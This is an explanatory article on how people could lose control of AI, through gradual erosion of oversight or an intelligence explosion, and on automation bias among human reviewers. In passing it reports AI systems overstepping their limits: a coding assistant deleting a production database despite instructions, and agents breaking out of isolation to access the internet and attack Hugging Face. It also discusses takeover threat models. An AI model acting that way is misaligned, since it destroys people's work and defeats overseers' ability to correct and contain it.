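# Loss of human control over AI: gradual erosion of oversight and the intelligence explosion

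## What losing control of AI means, and the two routes to it

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which people can no longer understand, correct or stop AI systems that matter, and cannot easily regain that ability. It could happen without a takeover or the deliberate release of a dangerous system. One route is gradual erosion, in which companies, hospitals and armies could hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each time for a good reason, until nobody can check the results or take the decisions back. The other is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems could take over the work of improving AI and make years of progress in months or less, too fast for the people in charge to follow. Neither process has fully played out anywhere, so much of the writing on both is argument and modelling, with measurements of the early stages only.

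The three abilities can fail one at a time. A bank may be able to switch off a trading program that none of its staff can explain. A hospital's staff may understand their scheduling software well but be unable to switch it off because nobody remembers how to run the wards without it. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a mathematical study of when an AI system should defer to a person, takes its definition of control from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an expert panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. By that definition, people have control if they can oversee a system and "adjust or halt its behavior" when it does something unwanted. Human oversight requires that the person watching the system have the knowledge, time and authority to overrule it.

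Official definitions of losing control differ in how severe the failure must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides developers in complying with the EU's AI Act, refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* requires more, that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same words. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, illustrate the difference with a real case in which a coding assistant wiped an entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This is arguably a loss of control under the European wording, but it falls far short of one under the stricter wording because people had no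 trouble regaining control.

### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control, based on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the chain of harm). A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

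They built the scale from 130 works on the future of AI. Forty scenarios in those works fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Twelve of the forty were concrete enough to estimate the damage in dollars, and four of those twelve end in extinction. They placed the twelve on a logarithmic scale on which $1 of damage is 0 and $550 trillion is 100. The line between a deviation and a bounded loss is $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. That is the $1 billion threshold American security agencies set in 2011 for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The least damaging of the twelve scenarios came to $30 billion, so all of them are more serious than a deviation.

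The scale provides useful vocabulary but is rather weak as a measurement. For lack of data, it uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so its two axes show the same number, and a harm that is modest each year but never ends has no proper place on the chart. The scale also leaves out human disempowerment, which was judged too uncertain to price. That omission matters here because a slow erosion of control would lead to disempowerment.

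Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a simpler distinction that handles it better. Starting from the 2026 edition of Bengio's report, the paper separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Even if regaining control were impossible, people would not necessarily go extinct. They could live on at the margins of a world whose course they could no longer change.

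### From Turing to a loss without a takeover

People worried about losing control of machines before computers existed. Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* imagined a country that had destroyed its machines for fear of what they might become, and Alan Turing cited it when he discussed the subject in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Turing's prediction that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing added that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control".

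In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The result is now called superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The argument has a gap, because a machine that can design its successor sets off an explosion only if the next improvement does not become too much harder to find. Later writers have tried to fill this gap with equations.

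Good called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage). So in the founding statement of the idea, people already depend on the machine's advice to control it.

For decades afterwards, writers mostly treated control as a threshold. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control incidents from public information, describes the older literature as assuming that a capable enough system either remained under human control or did not. The idea that people could lose control without an AI takeover became prominent much later. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 named this passive loss of control. People delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast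 for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. In active loss of control, the AI system itself behaves in ways that undermine control.

Active loss still gets most of the attention. The chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses only active loss, leaving passive loss to a footnote and parts of a chapter on human autonomy. The European code also emphasizes active loss. Its full definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, includes deception, power-seeking, self-replication and the autonomous creation of new AI systems among the possible sources of the risk, but not people's over-reliance on AI.

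### How developers build and improve an AI model

Developers have made much progress in AI without the better understanding of the human brain that I. J. Good thought building an ultraintelligent machine would take. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, loosely inspired by brain cells, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. During training, the computer adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Nobody writes rules for what the model should do, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, developers cannot fully predict what it will do.

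Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which penalises some outputs and rewards others, such as those that people prefer or those that a computer can check, like a correct proof or a program that runs. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

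An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Training with rewards can cause this. In one experiment that the 2026 report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Throughout training, reaching the spot had earned the same reward as reaching the coin, and the agent had learned to reach the spot.

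Developers can improve the next model with more or better data, better algorithms, or more compute, the computing power used to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. A finished model needs compute every time someone uses it, and a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering, needs much more. Researchers also need compute to test whether a new idea works before they risk a full training run on it.

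*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) distinguishes advances in hardware from advances in software. Better chips take years of manufacturing and construction, while a better algorithm or training method can be used almost immediately. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms, data and code alone, on roughly fixed hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider this the more pressing case, partly because the feedback loop is so fast.

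AI agents, systems that take actions to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could complete a loop in which AI improves AI. Developers make an agent by surrounding a model with software that gives it memory, a web browser and the means to run code. An agent that can write and test programs can do AI research. If the research yields a better model, the company can use that model for the next round. This is called recursive self-improvement, though authors differ on how strong the loop must be to qualify.

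### Three paths, two of them without a culprit

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out three ways in which people could lose control of AI. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded a company that supplies training data. They write about AI as a matter of national security.

The structural path is the gradual erosion of human control. Firms and armies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that accept it, so reliance grows through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Eventually the economy depends on AI much as it depends on the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. On a second, intentional path, one person releases a capable agent without safeguards and tells it, for instance, to survive and spread. Because that path requires a culprit,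 it is a problem of crime and sabotage, which the rest of this account leaves aside.

The accidental route is through what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research with no people in the loop. In the paper's hypothetical example, one AI system does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is then copied 10,000 times. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The paper's judgement that losing control of a recursion run at full speed is "highly likely and the default" also rests on argument. The paper argues that present safeguards are unreliable and that nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking the same loss of control.

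| | Erosion of control | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Probably years or decades | Months or less for what would have been years of progress |
| Who decides | Very many managers, officials and officers, each for their own organisation | A few AI companies, perhaps with their governments |
| Must the AI be misaligned? | No | Not for people to lose track; for most of the worst outcomes, yes |
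| Warning | Plenty of small signs, no single alarming event | Measurable signs, mostly inside companies, and little time to act on them |

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, say that an aligned system, one that robustly pursues what its developers intend, will remain controllable. If oversight erodes gradually, this is true only in a limited sense. The system would obey the off switch, but its owner would depend on it too much to use the switch, and might no longer know enough to judge the system's decisions.

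An intelligence explosion could also advance faster than humans could understand it, even if every system involved did what its developers wanted. The more serious dangers that Chan and colleagues describe, however, require misaligned systems that corrupt the training of their successors or break out of the environments meant to contain them. According to the 2026 report, some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect such behaviour in time.

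Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and rated the case for an active loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The main weakness they found was that the tests used artificial settings. Their evidence covers systems only up to mid-2025, and an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 partly addresses this weakness. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 of the company's agents, which were supposed to be working on security tests in isolation, coordinated with one another, accessed the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

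The same authors list signs that a software intelligence explosion is starting, including the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace at which algorithms become more efficient. Companies use their new systems internally first, so outsiders could miss both signs, and existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal use or do not specify what to report. Erosion happens more in the open, but no single step stands out as the one to object to. It might not always be slow, either. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that automation may hit whole sectors at once.

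The two routes also overlap, because an intelligence explosion could well begin as an erosion of control inside a handful of companies. A laboratory might let agents write its code, then run its experiments, then choose which experiments to run. Each step is the same kind of small, sensible decision that a bank or a hospital makes. Chan and colleagues warn that as researchers do less of the work themselves, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice when something has gone wrong.

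## How competition moves decisions from people to AI

In the usual account, control starts to erode because delegating to AI works. A grocery wholesaler, for example, might employ buyers who decide each morning what to order. An AI system makes those decisions in seconds, at any hour and for less money, and its orders are slightly better on average. The wholesaler lets it place the small orders, then all of them. Competitors see the wholesaler's prices fall and hand their own ordering to AI. Once every firm reorders minute by minute, a buyer who stops to check an order loses the stock to a rival. Some years later, the experienced buyers have retired, nobody has trained new ones, and switching the system off would leave the shelves empty. The head of purchasing still has the authority to overrule the system, but lacks the time and knowledge to judge when to do so.

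Hendrycks and colleagues divide this process into three stages. In the first, self-reinforcing dependence, AI systems start with emails and paperwork, go on to run departments and supply chains, and speed business up so much that firms need more AI to keep pace. In the second, irreversible entanglement, essential services and markets would risk collapse without AI, and people no longer have the skills to take over. In the third, cession of authority, AI systems have effective control, even though nobody has seized power and officials keep their posts. For example, a government cannot take AI out of its armed forces without endangering the country.

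Hendrycks and colleagues give no data on how far this process has gone in any industry, and entanglement need not lead to a loss of authority. People depend on the power grid, which the paper uses as a comparison, but they still control it because engineers understand it and can repair it and change how it runs. Dependence on AI leads to loss of control only if people also become unable to understand or correct the systems. The main reasons to expect this are the speed of the work and deskilling, which happens when people lose a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice.

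The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like*. He expected machine learning to make people much better at getting "what we can measure", which could cause a slow-rolling catastrophe. A company, for instance, can measure clicks far more easily than whether its customers are better off. He also feared that training would produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, come to dominate the systems they arise in and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. He thought failure would probably not look like a sudden attack by a powerful, malicious AI system.

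On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse such changes. They would have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves and would have no alternative to it. By then, AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world, and their goals would conflict with reversing the changes.

### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

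*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) has since made the fullest case for erosion. Its argument assumes less than Christiano's, because it works even if no AI system seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They think the bigger reason is that institutions cannot function without people's work, taxes and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

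Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. People can buy what they want mainly because they can do useful work, and firms make what people want because people can pay. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but someone has to know which sum to do. If AI can do both kinds of task, money will stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms will have less reason to make what workers need.

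Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push firms to hand decisions to AI. Strict human oversight will make a firm slower than competitors without it. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes also apply to human workers but mostly not to AI systems. Once people expect AI to take over a task, they stop learning it and employers stop teaching it, so AI becomes necessary sooner.

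They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through dividends or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Wages might not fall early enough to serve as a warning. In a simplified model based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. This makes the argument harder to test, because rising wages would fit both the hopeful view and the gloomy one.

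Governments need people as taxpayers, as soldiers and police, and as officials who apply the law with some discretion. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and can neglect their citizens because they hardly tax them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could do the same. An automated police force would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and it might detect a protest before it began. Laws that AI systems wrote and interpreted could become too complex for citizens to use without AI. The comparison with oil states gives the argument some support, but those states still need people to staff their security forces, so no country has yet tested the full argument.

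Culture is the most speculative part of the case. Ideas have always depended on people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its community tended to die out with it. AI systems that produce and pass on ideas among themselves would remove this limit. The main example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies would adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it fascinating.

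Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and public opinion can influence one another in ways that work against people, so the state may not restrain the economy, and public opinion may not restrain either. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing one problem can also create another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, the citizens are no longer poor, but they now depend on a state that does not depend on them. In the worst case, people lose all influence over what happens to them and can no longer get what they need to survive.

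### Two firms and a human reviewer

Competition can lead firms to a result that none of them wants, as the following example with invented numbers shows. Two delivery firms, A and B, use AI to plan their work, and each employs people to review the plans. Each firm earns $12 million a year before the costs below.

- Human review costs a firm $3 million.
- A firm without review works faster and takes $2 million of business from a rival that has kept it.
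- Each firm without review makes errors that cost $8 million. Half of this falls on the firm itself and half on its rival, because customers lose trust in the whole trade.

| What the firms do | Profit of A and B when each bears half the damage it causes | Profit of A and B under full liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | 9 and 9 | 9 and 9 |
| A drops it, B keeps it | 10 and 3 | 6 and 7 |
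| Both drop it | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

Without full liability, A earns $1 million more by dropping review, whatever B does. It earns $10 million instead of $9 million if B keeps review, and $4 million instead of $3 million if B drops it. B faces the same choice, so both firms drop review and earn $4 million each, when they could have earned $9 million each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

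The trap exists because a firm gains $5 million by dropping review ($3 million in saved costs and $2 million in new business) and bears only $4 million of the $8 million in damage that results. Making each firm liable for the full $8 million would remove the trap, because A would then earn more by keeping review whatever B did. Liability for more than five-eighths of the damage would be enough, as would a shared rule with a fine of more than $1 million for breaking it. A promise between the firms would not work by itself, since each could still earn an extra $1 million by breaking it.

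Better AI could change these numbers in two ways. First, speed could come to matter more. If a firm without review took $6 million of business instead of $2 million, dropping review would bring in $9 million and cost $8 million, so the trap would return even under full liability. Second, the AI could become so reliable that its errors cost only $2 million. Both firms would then earn $10 million without review, more than they earn with it. Neither would have a financial reason to regret the change, but nobody would be checking the AI any more. This kind of erosion may be the hardest to resist, because it comes without the accidents that usually prompt people to act.

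The liability remedy has some historical support. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list industries where firms once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. These races happened because companies could pass the costs of poor safety on to others. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a race ends once regulation makes companies bear those costs. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo is still operating, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

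They also name social media as an exception. Companies raced to build more compelling recommendation systems, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular system caused a particular harm. Liability works only when someone can trace the damage to its cause, which is harder for a slow decline in what managers understand about their own business than for a car crash.

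### Could people tell obedient AI to protect them?

If AI systems do what their owners say, the owners could tell them to protect human interests. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists a version of this among the main objections. Its version is that if people avoid the other dangers of AI, advanced AI might help them deal with gradual disempowerment by default.

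Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could lose control even while every AI system follows its instructions, because each instruction covers only a narrow task. One system raises a company's profits and another clears a ministry's backlog, but nobody has told any of them to keep people influential. Giving that instruction might hurt the owner's business. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that goes against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy.

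Wealth may not protect the owners for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's comparison of them to the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats lost to other people and had no superhuman advisers to warn them.

These replies are convincing for a single owner acting alone but weaker for many owners acting together, because obedient AI systems could help them negotiate and enforce an agreement. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people and better tools for collective bargaining. Even with obedient AI, firms A and B would still need a rule that binds them both, and people who own no AI would depend on the goodwill of those who do.

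### Would voters and regulators react?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in these scenarios are strangely passive. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process. In real societies, people who stand to lose from a new technology organise against it, others organise in response, and the technology changes course or stalls. Narayanan and Kapoor note, for example, that nuclear power provoked a backlash in many countries because its dangers were felt locally, and that this backlash severely limited its use.

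Jedlička adds that people also react to what they expect to happen. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to take over could set off a social upheaval before any AI system is able to take over. Jedlička calls this a social singularity. It would interrupt the smooth decline in human control that the gradual scenarios describe, though people would not necessarily remain in control.

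The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and they believe that intervention is still possible. They worry that companies would use their growing wealth to win over governments and the public, while AI policing made protest less effective. Jedlička is right, however, that they describe the pressures towards AI in much more detail than the resistance to it. Timing may matter more than whether people react at all. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so a public that reacts early has much more leverage than one that waits for proof. No evidence yet shows whether the public would react before losing that leverage, and Jedlička calls the paper's own historical comparisons "mainly heuristic".

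### The case for AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to expect people to hand over control to AI. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and to spread about as slowly. They argue that a new AI method has no effect on society until someone turns it into a useful product, people learn to use it, and firms and laws adapt, and that each step takes time however fast the methods improve.

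Electricity shows how long adaptation can take. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let them learn by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most of these systems relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

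Their most direct evidence on generative AI comes from an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults used such tools, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey is now more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of current use. It does show that a technology can have many users and still be used for only a small share of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But they argue that this need not make AI powerful, because people decide what it may do. They predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, which includes specifying what it should do, monitoring it and stepping in when it fails. Similarly, most jobs were once manual labour, and factory workers now spend much of their time supervising machines.

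They agree with the erosion argument that having a person approve every action wastes most of the benefit of automation, so the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less careful competitor. To keep control, they instead prefer methods such as regular audits, alarms that call a person in when something looks wrong, strict limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can undo. They expect companies to adopt these methods mostly because of market pressure, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

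The two-firm example shows that the market rewards control only when mistakes are visible and the firm that makes them bears the losses. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to cover the cases where these conditions fail, but their analysis excludes military AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think armed forces face the strongest pressure to give up authority to AI, and no regulator oversees rival states.

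### The replies

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest will set the pace of adoption. It says professionals do not wait for their employers to approve a chatbot. One study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a single year, and in a survey of government employees 51% used it daily or several times a week. The group is most concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces, and it sees little to stop the companies from using their own latest models immediately.

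The AI Futures Project also doubts that control can work indefinitely if the AI systems are misaligned. It considers monitoring and access limits valuable while AI is close to human ability, mainly because they give people time to find something better. It does not expect these measures to work against a system far more capable than the people who designed them.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. They added that even in high-risk professions, people use AI mostly for mundane tasks.

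The two sides' figures are compatible, since many people can use AI without using it much. But the erosion of control depends on who makes the decisions. The surveys count as users both a lawyer who asks an AI system to look for mistakes in a contract and one who files an AI-written brief unread, though only the second has given the decision away. One remark by Narayanan and Kapoor even supports the erosion argument. They write that in fields such as legal services and scientific research, competition is so strong that AI's productivity gains feed arms races and do not benefit society. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues describe as self-reinforcing dependence, in which each firm needs more AI because its rivals have more.

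Other critics dispute the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed their brains. If AI takes over even most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, it is unclear what work people would move to next. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would do control work, but this assumes that they will remain good at judging decisions they no longer make.

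They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, in laws, institutions and the time it takes to run real-world experiments. But their forecast of slow change is clearly more likely to hold if there is no intelligence explosion.

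### Observations and projections

Almost all the evidence about this process concerns its beginning. There is good evidence that AI use has spread quickly in some professions, that unregulated firms have often competed by neglecting safety, and that some governments have neglected citizens they did not need to tax. The best long-run economic measure, labour's share of American output, shows no erosion so far. It had stayed near 60% for more than a century when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025. Their claim that it could fall towards zero is a projection that assumes AI will become a better substitute for people in nearly all work. The claim that people could never recover their influence is also a projection.

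Estimates of the probability are personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. 80,000 Hours also takes the problem seriously but says it is very uncertain about the probability.

Better measurement could narrow the disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, and whether new laws are becoming too complex for citizens to understand. Hours of use are a poor substitute because, as the AI Futures Project points out, an official could get the numbers for a national tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session.

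## Why human checks on automated decisions weaken

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI by monitoring it and stepping in when it fails. People have done this kind of work in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits for decades, and psychologists have studied how well they do it.

Suppose an AI system decides applications for housing benefit and an official checks its decisions. The official needs knowledge, time and authority, as all human oversight does. She also needs to see the facts of each case and have some reason to object. Automation can weaken all five. She may see a summary instead of the application. She gets out of practice because she decides fewer cases herself, and she has less time for each check because the number of decisions grows faster than the number of officials. Overruling the system may require a written justification while agreeing takes one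 click, so she rarely uses her authority. After months of correct decisions, she stops expecting mistakes and has less reason to object.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who also watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation did, because the situation is unusual, but the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who has only watched a machine for a long time may be a beginner again. A beginner trying to bring a process to a new level overshoots and makes it swing around the target, while an experienced operator gets it there smoothly with a few adjustments.

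Knowledge fades in the same way, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had built up under manual control, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who must take over within seconds has no time to do so.

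Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can reduce the need for constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

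A company usually installs a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow in the time available, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, with few measurements, and it concerns machines that follow fixed rules. Newer experiments support its point about skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), ran randomised experiments with software developers who were learning a new programming library. Using AI weakened the developers' understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly faster on average. These developers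 failed to gain a skill, whereas Bainbridge's operators lost one, but both were left less able to check the machine's work.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka measured it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students steered a simple simulated aircraft while watching a map and several gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

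Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked only 0.18 of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. On average they underestimated the aid's reliability, so blind faith does not explain these errors. They still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without the aid, so an employer who looked only at overall performance would have good reason to install it.

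Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people used AI suggestions to label data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

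A language model can also argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of these with a chatbot. The researchers told some chatbots to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the accurate chatbot 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

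The questions were so hard that people in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. The result therefore applies best to reviewers who cannot work out the answer themselves. Many offices also give reviewers little feedback. If an official wrongly approves a refusal of housing benefit and the applicant never appeals, the official will probably never learn of the mistake.

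Other studies find less automation bias, or find that people trust automated advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy with members of the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that the AI fails to mention, the other error Skitka measured.

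*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by working fast, for tasks they had no stake in. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Some of the bias seen in laboratories may therefore come from participants who had no reason to check carefully.

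But having a stake does not always make people careful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Only 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

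Some users asked for complete messages to romantic partners and appeared to send them word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Yet users gave the conversations that raised concern more thumbs-up ratings than average. Such ratings are a poor check on AI, because people may see no reason to object to advice that pleases them. Among rated conversations, the share that raised concern also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of user who gives ratings may have changed. The study did not look for overlooked bugs, so its low figure for software does not show that programmers check AI's work well.

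### The reviewer's arithmetic

Even a careful reviewer can check only so much. Suppose the benefits official spends five minutes on each decision. She can check 96 in an eight-hour day, and she spots 90% of the errors in the decisions she checks. If she picks them at random, the number of errors she catches per day is, on average:

errors caught = decisions checked × error rate × share of errors spotted

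Suppose a reviewer checks 96 randomly chosen decisions a day and catches 90% of the errors among them. If the system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, there are 10 errors a day, and she catches an average of about 0.86 (96 × 0.01 × 0.9). If the system then improves so that only 0.1% of its decisions are wrong, and the office uses it for 10,000 decisions a day, there are still 10 errors a day, but she catches only about 0.09.

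| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Errors per day | 10 | 10 |
| Errors the official catches per day | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Working days between catches | about 1 | about 12 |
| Officials needed to check every decision | 11 | 105 |

The change cuts each applicant's risk of a wrong decision to a tenth of what it was, but the official now catches almost none of the errors. She finds a mistake only about once every 12 working days, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that she will look less carefully as a result, so the 90% is probably too high.

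If she worked faster, at 30 seconds per decision, she could review 960 a day, nearly all of the original 1,000. She would catch more errors than before as long as she spotted more than 9% of the errors in the decisions she reviewed. People who approve the actions of AI agents do not always catch even that share.

### How people supervise AI agents

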